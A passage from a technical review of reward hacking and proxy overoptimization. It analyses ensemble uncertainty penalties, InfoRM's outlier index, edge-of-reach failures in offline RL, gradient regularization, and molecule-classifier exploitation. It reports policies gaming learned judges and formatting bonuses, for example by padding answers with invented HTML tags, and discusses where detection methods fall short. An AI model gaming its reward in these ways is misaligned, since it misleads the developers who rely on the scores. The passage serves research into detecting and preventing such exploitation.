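where $R$ is the true reward, $C$ is an error common to every model, and $e_i$ is an error of model $i$ alone. The variance depends only on the differences between the scores, and $C$ cancels out of every difference. A policy that raises $C$ gains the full amount and pays no penalty for it.

Suppose five reward models were trained on answers of up to 100 words, among which longer answers were usually better. Beyond 100 words, the models add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points per extra word. At 300 extra words, the average bonus is 6 points and the variance is 0.18, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the deduction is only 0.09. The penalized score keeps rising until the answer has 10,000 extra words. Under the lowest-score rule, the score never stops rising, because every model gives longer answers higher scores.

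Real policies behaved in similar ways. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were lists. After training, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

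Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In this report's terms, the policy then exploits a shared coverage error. An uncertainty penalty can fail in such a case, so its failure does not rule out exploitation.

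The evidence about lists is a little weaker than the evidence about the other habits. The researchers plotted these trends for an ensemble that averaged its scores, and only three of the five policies trained on its individual members reached the 50% share of lists, so taking the lowest score instead might have reduced that habit.

The judge's scores can also be wrong if it shares errors with the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues' main judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller reward models. When they switched to PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, they found more overoptimization. A recovery measured by the first judge could therefore partly reflect errors it shared with the reward models.

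### Disagreement without exploitation

Reward models can also disagree about outputs that weren't produced by optimizing against them. Suppose the five models were trained on English prose, and a person submits a good answer written as a Portuguese poem. The scores might be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The variance is 2, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty takes a point off the answer's score even though nobody has exploited the reward models.

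If a policy drifts toward unfamiliar outputs because the prompts change or because training is noisy, an uncertainty penalty will push it back. Its true reward may then recover, even though the drop came from ordinary coverage error rather than exploitation. The penalty can also steer the policy away from unfamiliar outputs that are better than the familiar ones.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) estimates uncertainty with a single reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. It presents its penalty as a way to keep the policy where the reward model's uncertainty is low and stop it from exploring strategies that might hack the reward. This equates uncertainty with exploitation, but a reward model can have low uncertainty about an exploit and high uncertainty about an honest answer.

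Some measures of uncertainty reflect noise in the ratings rather than gaps in what the proxy has learned. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists reward models that predict both the average rating and this noise. If half of all readers love a joke and half hate it, such a model may predict the average exactly and still report high uncertainty.

These considerations suggest rough values for an uncertainty penalty in the earlier table of invented probabilities. The penalty might have a 70% chance of helping against exploitation, since it would sometimes fail because the reward models share errors, and the same chance against coverage error. It might have only a 20% chance against optimizer failure, because exact reward models never disagree and the penalty then does nothing. (Imperfect models may still disagree about the garbled text that an unstable run produces.) With the same priors as before, a success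 would raise the probability of exploitation from 0.50 to 0.58 and that of coverage error from 0.30 to 0.35, while optimizer failure would fall from 0.20 to 0.07. Success would therefore be decent evidence that the proxy was involved, but almost no evidence about whether the policy had exploited it.

### An index of unfamiliar outputs

In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to detect overoptimization using a reward model's internal representation. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, for example 128, and is trained to keep what predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They found that bad answers from an optimized policy often lay far from the reference policy's answers in this compressed space.

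The Cluster Separation Index measures this. A program groups the optimized policy's answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest reference answer, multiplies that distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and adds up the results. If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them instead form a second cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125.

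Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average previous change. In the example it changed by 75, so training would stop if earlier changes had averaged 3. In one of their real runs, with an ordinary reward model as the proxy, the index rose abruptly between steps 600 and 700. But if the index rises by the same amount at every check, each change equals the average of the earlier ones, so a policy that lengthens its answers gradually might never trigger the rule.

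The index uses neither the proxy's score nor the true reward, so it measures unfamiliarity. To connect it with reward hacking, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as hacked if they were severely repetitive, refused harmless requests or strayed far from the question. Across 16 datasets, the outlying answers were usually the ones labelled as hacked.

This shows that the index finds bad answers, which is useful for deciding when to stop. But GPT-4 judged only the symptoms, and an unstable training run can also produce repetitive text, even when the proxy scores it low. To show that the outliers were exploits, the researchers would have needed to check that the proxy overrated them more than it overrated comparable answers.

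The link between outliers and bad answers also depends on the compressed space. Miao and colleagues found that some outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation were not overoptimized, so an engineer cannot assume that outliers are a warning sign in every model's representation.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

The selective penalty that He and colleagues used for image generation comes closer to the definition of exploitation, because it takes the direction of the disagreement into account. They rank each image against the others in its batch, once by the proxy and once by each of two other reward models, and compute

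$$u(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(w_1(x)+w_2(x)\bigr),$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% and 30% according to the other models, gets 0.70. An image that the proxy ranks low and the others rank high gets a negative value. The KL penalty initially applies only to the tenth of the images with the highest values, and that share then grows or shrinks as the average value changes.

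The table compares the results on two tasks, with HPSv3 again as the measure of overall quality. The second task was to draw the right objects in the right number, color and position.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Object accuracy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
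| Selective penalty | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Selective penalty and diversity bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty recovered about two-thirds of the lost quality on the text task and three-fifths on the object task, with almost no loss in proxy score. Stopping training earlier would normally have lost some of the gain in proxy score, as the ordinary KL penalty did. Less optimization alone therefore can't easily explain the recovery under the selective penalty, which makes it better evidence about the proxy's errors than the recovery under the ordinary penalty.

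But besides applying the penalty selectively, those runs reset the reference policy periodically and used a KL coefficient four times as large. Ackermann et al. found with language models that resets alone can sometimes improve the frontier. He et al. did not test the selection by itself, or apply the penalty to a random tenth of the images, which would have shown how much the choice of images mattered.

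The three models also measure different things. The proxy checks spelling, while the other two rate an image's appeal and, in one case, its match to the prompt. A plain white sign with perfect lettering could rank high on the proxy and low on the others without any model being wrong. Penalizing that image makes sense if the engineer also cares about appearance, but the models then disagree because the proxy ignores appearance, not because it misread the text. The other two models measure some of what the proxy leaves out, so part of the recovery may come from a better definition of a good image.

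The selection also takes the highest-ranked tenth from the start, so it flags images in the first batch, before any training has steered the generator toward the proxy's mistakes. To tell whether the flagged images are exploits, one would need to know whether training made such images more common, and whether it did so because the proxy scored them highly.

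## Does the failure persist when the proxy is exact?

An engineer can test whether a proxy's errors caused a failure by repeating the training with the same settings but with the true reward in place of the proxy. If quality still collapses, the proxy's errors cannot be the whole cause, but if the collapse disappears, they were at least a necessary part of it. This test is possible in simulations and on questions with known answers, but rarely elsewhere, because engineers usually use a proxy when they cannot calculate the true reward.

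When Sims, Lu and colleagues removed the errors from a learned model used to train simulated robots from recorded data, most of the policies failed completely (*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Researchers in this field had used uncertainty penalties for several years, believing that these stopped policies from exploiting such errors.

### Training inside a learned model

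In *offline* reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, such as logs of a robot's movements, without acting in the real environment. A *model-based* method first uses the recordings to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. The policy then trains inside this model. Its total reward there is the proxy, and what it would get in the real environment is the true reward.

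Small prediction errors add up over many steps, so engineers keep the practice runs, or *rollouts*, short. Each one starts from a recorded state and may last only one to five steps, although the real task lasts far longer. To take account of what happens later, the method also trains a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each practice step, it updates the estimate:

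$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state, $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\gamma$ (often 0.99) makes later rewards count slightly less. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, because the method corrects one of its estimates with another. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest $Q$.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) warned in *MOPO* that a policy trained in this way "may exploit these regions where the model is inaccurate". They therefore subtracted $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each reward, where $u$ estimates the dynamics model's error. They proved that if $u$ is never smaller than the actual error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model cannot exceed its true return, so a policy that scores well despite the penalty must also do well in reality. In practice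 they estimated $u$ from the variance that the learned models predicted, and the penalty substantially improved results on standard benchmarks. Later methods measured uncertainty differently but explained the penalty's benefit in the same way.

If that explanation were complete, a penalty would be unnecessary with a perfect dynamics model. The model's error would be zero, so $u$ could be zero everywhere, and a policy's return in the model would equal its true return.

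### Better dynamics, worse policies

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. This reduces the penalties on model uncertainty to zero, so all the methods that rely on them become identical. The table shows the results for MOBILE, the best of these methods, and for the researchers' own method, RAVL, which corrects the value function instead of penalizing uncertainty about the dynamics.

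Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah are simulated robots with one leg, two legs and two legs respectively. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, the "mixed" ones from the course of its training, and the "medium-expert" ones include an expert's. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. (The published figures for HalfCheetah medium are inconsistent, so the table leaves them out.)

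| Recordings | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
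| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |

MOBILE's average score over these eight datasets fell from 99 to 34 when the dynamics model was made exact. The policy lost more than 80% of its score on five of the datasets, but its score barely changed on HalfCheetah mixed, and it kept about two-thirds of its score on Hopper mixed.

This shows that model errors are not necessary for a collapse. They could still have contributed to the failures with learned dynamics that led researchers to add penalties. To check this, Sims and colleagues examined training with a learned model and no penalty. The value estimates rose above 10 billion. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 100, so estimates that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step. But the rewards the policy received in the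 model were below 10 and no higher than the true ones. On Walker2d medium-expert, for example, both averaged 3.96. The error therefore had to be in the value function, since the policy had not found states where the dynamics model predicted huge rewards.

### States at the edge of reach

Sims and colleagues traced the error to the short rollouts. Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most one position per step, the recordings cover positions 0 to 2, and each rollout lasts three steps. A rollout from position 2 can reach position 3 after one step, position 4 after two, and position 5 only after the third and last. Position 5 is an *edge-of-reach state*, a state that some policy can reach on the final step but no policy can reach earlier.

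The update for the move from 4 to 5 uses the value estimate at position 5. Rollouts always end there, so the policy never takes an action from position 5 and no update corrects that estimate. Some rollouts may also end at position 3, but others continue past it, and their rewards correct its value.

If the true value at position 5 is 10 and the network's untrained guess is 50, the error of 40 passes backward through the updates. It adds 39.6 to the estimate for moving from 4 to 5, 39.2 for 3 to 4, and 38.8 for 2 to 3, so the policy learns to go right. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would soon reach position 5, receive low rewards and correct the mistake, but here it cannot, however long training lasts.

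A guess that was too low would do less damage, because the policy would avoid position 5. Because the policy chooses the highest estimates, it ends up with overestimates even when the errors go in both directions. The errors can also grow, because one network produces all the estimates. Raising the value at position 4 may also raise it at position 5, which makes the next update larger.

With real robots or random dynamics, a state may be possible but extremely unlikely to occur before the last step. Sims and colleagues widen the definition to include such states.

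### Correcting 0.4% of the states

Sims and colleagues tested this account in a simple environment where a point moves around a plane. The point starts somewhere in a square, each action shifts it by a chosen amount, and the reward depends on its position. They trained the policy with the true dynamics, but in rollouts of only 10 steps, while the full task lasted 30.

Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to move toward places it had not yet visited. After about 160 rounds, it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance had collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward.

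A plot of this run would look much like overoptimization, with performance rising and then collapsing while the learned score keeps rising. Stopping early would have preserved some of the gain. An engineer might have concluded that the policy was exploiting errors in the reward or the dynamics, but both were exact.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. The correction affected only 0.4% of the states that came up in training, but it restored learning completely. It did not hold the policy near its starting point or shorten its training, so the recovery is hard to attribute to less optimization. Because the correction was so specific, its success is strong evidence that incorrect values at those states caused the failure, at least in this small environment.

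Nobody knows the correct values in a realistic task, so RAVL uses an approximation. It trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates at the next state. Engineers apply the same rule to ensembles of reward models, but here it applies to value estimates. In the simple environment, the value functions disagreed much more about edge-of-reach states than about other states, and the method depends on this difference.

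With the value function under control, RAVL averaged about 96 in the table with learned dynamics and 98 with true dynamics. This suggests that on these benchmarks, errors in the dynamics model reduced the policy's performance only slightly, and the large failures came from the value function.

### Why the earlier penalties worked

The penalties improved scores, but Sims and colleagues think they did so by accident. A dynamics model is usually less certain far from the recordings, and edge-of-reach states tend to be far from them too. Penalizing uncertain dynamics therefore also discourages the policy from visiting states where the value function is wrong.

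Sims and colleagues compared the penalty from Yu and colleagues with the disagreement among RAVL's value functions, which approximates the correction that the value estimates needed. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper mixed, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. Even the highest of these modest correlations means that one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The results fit the proposed explanation but do not prove that the penalty worked by correcting the value estimates. A more direct test would train the policy on the true dynamics while keeping Yu and colleagues' penalty, still calculated from the learned models. If performance recovered, the penalty could not have been correcting errors in the dynamics. Sims and colleagues do not report that experiment.

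The result may also be weaker evidence about other tasks. Dynamics models for these benchmarks were already very accurate over short rollouts, so a policy had little error to exploit. Sims and colleagues describe model error as a separate problem that can occur alongside the one they found. On a harder benchmark, where the policy learns from images, they kept an uncertainty penalty as well as the value correction because it improved results. *SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) also divides the problem into two parts, and argues that training on data collected by a different policy can slow learning even when the dynamics are exact.

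If the value function is the problem, longer rollouts should help, because they rely less on its estimates. After a rollout of $H$ steps, the estimate at the final state has a weight of $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512, so the error of 40 from the earlier example would shrink to 38, 21 and about 0.2. But the dynamics model's errors accumulate over longer rollouts. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also describes this trade-off.

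*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 33 datasets. Its method had no uncertainty penalty and used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, and it performed about as well as the leading methods with penalties. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't show that model error was harmless, because the method still ended a rollout when measured uncertainty grew too high.

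### Exploitation of a different score

The policy in the simple environment went to edge-of-reach states because the value function overrated them, far more than it overrated states where training could correct its estimates. That fits the definition of exploitation. So researchers were right that their policies were exploiting something learned, but on these benchmarks it was mainly the value function rather than the dynamics model.

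The failure is either exploitation or optimizer failure, depending on which score one treats as the proxy. Sims and colleagues made the policy's return in the dynamics model exact, and training still failed, so if that return is the proxy, this is optimizer failure. But the training procedure also contains a second learned score, which the policy exploited. Replacing one score with the truth therefore tests only whether the policy was exploiting that score.

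The mistaken diagnosis implied that better dynamics models would produce better policies. When Sims and colleagues gradually blended the true dynamics into the learned dynamics on Walker2d medium-expert, adjusting the strength of the usual penalty as they went, the method instead failed as the model became more accurate.

This failure should be less common in the language-model experiments described so far, because the policy normally writes a complete answer before the proxy scores it. Training therefore does not depend on a guess about what would have happened after an artificial cutoff.

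### A language model with a checked answer

Math problems allow a similar test for language models, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Ackermann and colleagues trained models with this kind of reward and found what they call a form of reward hacking.

They were testing *gradient regularization*. The gradient shows how the average score changes as the policy's parameters change, and its length measures how steep the score is. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared length from the objective:

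$$J(\phi) - c\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters and $c$ sets the strength. This favors policies for which small changes in the parameters make little difference to the score. To estimate the effect, the program takes a small trial step along the gradient and measures how much the gradient changes.

The reasoning is that a sharp peak in the proxy is often a mistake. If two very similar answers can differ in true quality by at most half a point, but the proxy scores them two points apart, the proxy must be wrong about the difference. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy is less accurate on the outputs of a policy that often produces such pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose from a fixed set of tokens. It also doesn't cover broad errors. For example, a reward model that overrates apologies however they are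 phrased may have no sharp peak to avoid.

Unlike a KL penalty, the method does not hold the policy near the reference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started with 46.3% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and reached 54.8% with ordinary training and 57.6% with the regularizer. The table groups the test problems by how often the original model solved problems of the same subject and level.

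| Original accuracy for the category | Before training | Ordinary, step 250 | Ordinary, step 1,000 | Regularized, step 250 | Regularized, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

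Between steps 250 and 1,000, ordinary training improved accuracy on the easiest problems and reduced it on all the others. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the policy concentrated on easy questions to hack the reward. But accuracy on the harder problems was still above its starting level. Accuracy fell most in the second-easiest group, by 2.3 points, compared with only 0.9 points in the hardest group.

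### Is it exploitation?

If the checker is exact, it scores a correct answer to an easy question accurately, so earning more points through such answers is not exploitation as defined here.

The change also did not improve the policy's average score on the test problems, which must have fallen after step 250. For the average to rise, a gain of 0.9 points in the easiest group would have to outweigh losses of at least 0.9 points in every other group, so the easiest group would have to contain more than half the problems. It can't be that large, because the original model's overall accuracy would then have been above 46.3%. A policy that was successfully gaming the checker should have been getting a higher score from it. Overfitting to the training problems or unstable updates would explain the decline more naturally, and the regularizer could help with either.

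One could defend the label by saying that developers want a model that improves on all kinds of problems, and that average accuracy is only a proxy for this. A model that neglected hard problems could then score well while missing the real goal. That is a reasonable complaint about how the objective weighs different problems, but it does not mean that any answer received too high a score. It also fits the results poorly, since average accuracy fell too.

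The formatting bonus in the reward provides a better argument for exploitation. The program gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 1 more for signs of orderly reasoning, such as numbered lists or the words "First" and "Next". A wrong answer with these signs could earn half as much as a correct answer without them. If the policy gave up accuracy to collect these points, it was exploiting the bonus. Ackermann and colleagues do not report the bonus separately for these runs, so the MATH results don't show whether this happened.

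In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the formatting rewards totalled 3 points and the correctness reward was 2. Without the regularizer, the 0.5-billion-parameter model followed the format slightly better but got fewer answers right. Ackermann and colleagues call this a kind of reward hacking even though neither part of the reward is faulty by itself. The label is easier to justify here because the combined score, as a measure of correctness, overrates a wrong answer in perfect format, and training improved format while correctness fell.

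### The same problems with a learned judge

Ackermann and colleagues also trained on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge of correctness. The judge saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The formatting rewards stayed the same. Comparing these runs with those that used the exact check shows the effect of removing the judge's errors. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

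| Model and source of the correctness score | Before training | No regularizer | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, exact check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 billion, learned judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, exact check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5 billion, learned judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a regularizer, the larger model reached 72.9% with the exact check and collapsed to 1.9% with the judge. This is the opposite of what happened to the simulated robots, and it indicates that the judge's errors were necessary for the collapse (though the larger model had only one run per setting). The corresponding runs with the smaller model suggest that the policy exploited those errors, rather than that a noisy judge merely disrupted training. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell,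 and the policy filled its answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. These features make an answer no better, so they most likely spread because the judge rewarded them.

The exact check also helps explain why the KL penalty worked with the judge. For the larger model, the penalty raised accuracy by almost 54 points with the judge but made almost no difference with the exact check. If it had mainly been fixing some general instability in training, it should have helped in both cases. For the smaller model, the penalty reduced accuracy by 8 points with the exact check and raised it by 3.5 with the judge, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty's strength for these problems, so a weaker one might have done less harm.

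Gradient regularization helped in all four rows. It added 3 to 4 points with the exact check, where there was no judge to exploit, so its success alone doesn't show whether the proxy was at fault. The gains of 20 and 66 points with the judge are too large for that general benefit to explain. With the judge, the regularized models were still 15 and 8 points less accurate than models trained with the exact check, so some of the judge's influence remained. The regularized runs also used a higher learning rate, which Ackermann and colleagues chose because it worked better for that method.

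A more capable judge reduced the damage too. The smaller model did about as well with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularizer as it did with the original judge and gradient regularization.

### Results with reward models

Responses to general instructions can't be checked exactly, so Ackermann and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano and also used GPT-4.1 Nano to judge the results. These are the early-stopped runs in which a KL penalty improved on no penalty. Gradient regularization raised the win rate above that of the KL penalty by 1.6 points for the smallest and middle policies and 6.4 points for the largest. When they repeated the whole procedure three times for the middle size, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, but resetting the reference policy worked better than gradient regularization with the most accurate of the three reward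 models.

The results for Reddit summaries were less favorable. In a small test with one run per setting, gradient regularization reached 58.4% at best, almost four points below the tuned KL penalty in the main experiment, which used a model of the same size. The two experiments may have differed in other ways.

In another experiment with summaries, Ackermann and colleagues used a gold model to label pairs of the policy's own outputs, then measured how well the reward model predicted those labels. Under strong gradient regularization, its predictions became more accurate than before policy training began. They did not observe this with a KL penalty or with resets. This is closer to direct evidence that the method leads the policy to outputs on which the proxy is accurate. But the reward model had not changed, and its predictions could also improve if the policy's answers came to differ more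 clearly in quality, because the better answer in each pair would be easier to pick.

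## Was the proxy already wrong before optimization began?

Engineers who cannot replace a proxy with the true objective can still check how accurate the proxy was before optimization. If it already misjudged high-scoring outputs, similar errors afterwards may not show that the optimizer was exploiting it. For this reason, two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

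The experiment concerns drug design. A generator proposes new molecules, and a classifier predicts whether each one will act on a particular protein in the body. The generator is optimized to raise the classifier's confidence, which is the proxy. The true reward is the molecule's activity in a laboratory test.

### One score to raise and two to watch

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, looked for exploitation by comparing classifiers that chemists would normally treat as interchangeable. For each of three proteins, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, they took public data and randomly split the known molecules into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, then trained three random forests. Each forest consisted of 100 decision trees. Each tree classifies a molecule as active or inactive, and the forest's confidence is the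 share of trees that classify it as active.

The *optimized classifier* was trained on the first half of the data and supplied the score that the generator optimized. The *same-data control* was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the *new-data control* was trained on the other half. If a molecule gets 0.9 from the optimized classifier and 0.3 from the same-data control, its high score depends on randomness in training one random forest. If only the new-data control gives it a low score, the high score depends on which molecules happened to be in the first half.

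Renz and colleagues ran three different generators ten times on each protein. The optimized score rose, but both control scores lagged behind it, and the new-data control score sometimes fell. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, adds that the gap was larger for the new-data control than for the same-data control. The generated molecules came to resemble the first half of the data more than the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the optimized classifier, and advised chemists to stop optimizing when the control scores stop rising.

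### The classifiers disagreed from the start

This conclusion assumes that the three classifiers would have agreed about ordinary molecules with high scores. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) tested that assumption in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They held out a tenth of the molecules, split the rest in half and trained the three classifiers as before. Few held-out molecules had high scores, so they enlarged the held-out set about tenfold by adding close variants, made by swapping small chemical groups.

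The classifiers already disagreed about these held-out molecules, which no generator had optimized. The average difference between the optimized classifier's score and the new-data control's score grew with the optimized score, reaching about 0.3 among the highest-scoring molecules for all three proteins. For EGFR, the best held-out molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimized classifier and below 0.2 on the new-data control. A generator that only found more molecules like these would leave the control score near 0.2.

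The selection effect explains some of this disagreement. The resemblance to the first half of the data also existed before optimization, at least for EGFR and DRD2, where the top-scoring 5% of held-out molecules showed the same bias.

Langevin and colleagues checked whether the initial disagreement was large enough to explain the whole gap. They calculated *tolerance intervals*, the ranges in which most control scores should fall if generated molecules behave like held-out molecules with the same optimized scores. Suppose the held-out molecules give these results.

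| Optimized score | New-data control scores, equally common |
|---|---|
| About 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| About 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |

At some point in the run, the generator produces one molecule that scores 0.3 and three that score 0.6, an average of 0.525. For each molecule, a program draws ten control scores at random from the matching row. The 40 draws should average about 0.275, with 95% of them between 0.1 and 0.5. If the generated molecules' actual control score is 0.25, it falls within that range, and the initial disagreement could account for the gap. A control score of 0.05 would fall below the range and suggest that the generator had found a fault that the held-out molecules don't show.

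In the real calculation, Langevin and colleagues divided the optimized scores into 25 ranges and repeated the procedure throughout each run. Neither control score fell below its interval for any of the three proteins.

They then built two tasks on which the classifiers nearly agreed at the start. One used 173 molecules with a common chemical core, tested against the protein ALDH1. The researchers paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. The other task used the JAK2 data again, but with 200 trees in each forest and at least three molecules behind each tree's vote, so that a single odd molecule could no longer decide the vote. On both tasks, the generators raised the optimized score and the control scores rose with it, with no major gap between them.

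### What can hide inside an interval

Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the generators might still have exploited biases. A control score inside its interval shows only that the initial disagreement could explain the gap.

The test is also lenient. The control curves show averages over many generated molecules, but the intervals, as the paper describes them, reflect the spread of individual molecules. In the example, individual control scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the average over 100 independent molecules should be within about 0.03 of the expected 0.275. An average of 0.15 would be much too low to be due to chance, but it would still be well inside the interval. The margin would be wider than 0.03 in practice, because molecules from one generator resemble each other. Comparing the observed average with the expected average would have been a stricter test.

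The data also contained few active molecules, with only 40 of 842 for EGFR, 59 of 842 for DRD2, and 140 of 667 for JAK2. A tenth of the EGFR data contains about four active molecules, and each half of the remainder has about 18. Adding variants makes the curves smoother, but the variants all come from the same few molecules. For EGFR, the held-out scores stopped at about 0.6, so generated molecules that scored higher could not be compared with held-out molecules that scored as high.

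Even a precise version of the test would use the matched-score baseline, so it would not detect an optimizer that only makes overrated outputs more common, as with the one-in-a-thousand fault. Langevin and colleagues are right that the disagreement was there from the start, but that disagreement may still have led the generator toward the overrated molecules.

The occasional fall in the new-data control score is harder to attribute to initial disagreement. If ordinary molecules with higher optimized scores also tend to have higher control scores, a generator that finds more of them should raise the control score, even if slowly. The starting molecules may partly explain the fall. Renz and colleagues began from a random sample of ChEMBL, a large public database, and many of those molecules may have been unlike the classifiers' training data.

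Langevin and colleagues also changed the starting molecules when they built their two new tasks. They began from the held-out set, arguing that starting anywhere else builds a distribution shift into the procedure. This is sensible advice for chemists, but the gap could therefore have disappeared because the classifiers agreed, because the generators started closer to the data, or for both reasons.

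The exploitation account also predicts that the gap will shrink when the classifiers agree, because there are then fewer individual errors to exploit. The result is still informative because it shows that the classifiers kept agreeing under optimization on these two tasks, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed at the start and then diverged.

Classifiers can agree that a molecule is active and still be wrong. In the ALDH1 task, the pairing made the two halves of the data very similar, so the new-data control probably shared many of the optimized classifier's mistakes. One of the generators produced molecules that no chemist would want as drugs, with the same ring repeated many times and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. It did much the same on the modified JAK2 task. Langevin and colleagues regard poor chemistry as largely separate from the gap between scores,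 but it does mean that control scores can rise with the optimized score while the molecules are useless.

The new-data control can also be the classifier that is wrong. Suppose the active molecules belong to two chemical families, and by chance most of one family is in the first half of the data. The optimized classifier may correctly recognize new members of that family while the control misses them. The gap would look like exploitation, but the generated molecules would be active. With about 20 active molecules in each half of the EGFR data, this could easily happen. Laboratory tests of the generated molecules would have settled which classifier was right, but neither research group had any.

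### Stopping when the controls stall

Renz and colleagues' advice to stop early makes sense under either account. Suppose the optimized score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.7, while the new-data control rises from 0.15 to 0.20 and stays there. If the generator is exploiting the optimized classifier, the last stretch of optimization only finds more of that classifier's errors. If the classifiers never agreed about high-scoring molecules, the last stretch still raises the optimized classifier's confidence without independent evidence of greater activity, and the generator may produce stranger molecules.

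Both accounts imply that optimization should stop at 0.5, so better molecules from early stopping would not be evidence for one over the other. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has the same limitation.

The rule also has drawbacks. Langevin and colleagues point out that training the control uses up data that could have improved the optimized classifier, which matters a great deal when there are only 40 active molecules. And if the control is the classifier that is wrong, as in the example of the two families, stopping when its score stalls misses good candidates.

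### Later work on molecules

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, took up the dispute and wrote that the earlier studies had not led to a consensus. They divide a predictor's overestimate into two parts. Let $\hat f$ be the predictor trained on the available data, $f_\infty$ the same type of predictor trained on unlimited data, and $f^*$ the true property. Averaged over the generated molecules and over the datasets that researchers might have collected,

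$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f - f^*] = \mathbb{E}[\hat f - f_\infty] + \mathbb{E}[f_\infty - f^*].$$

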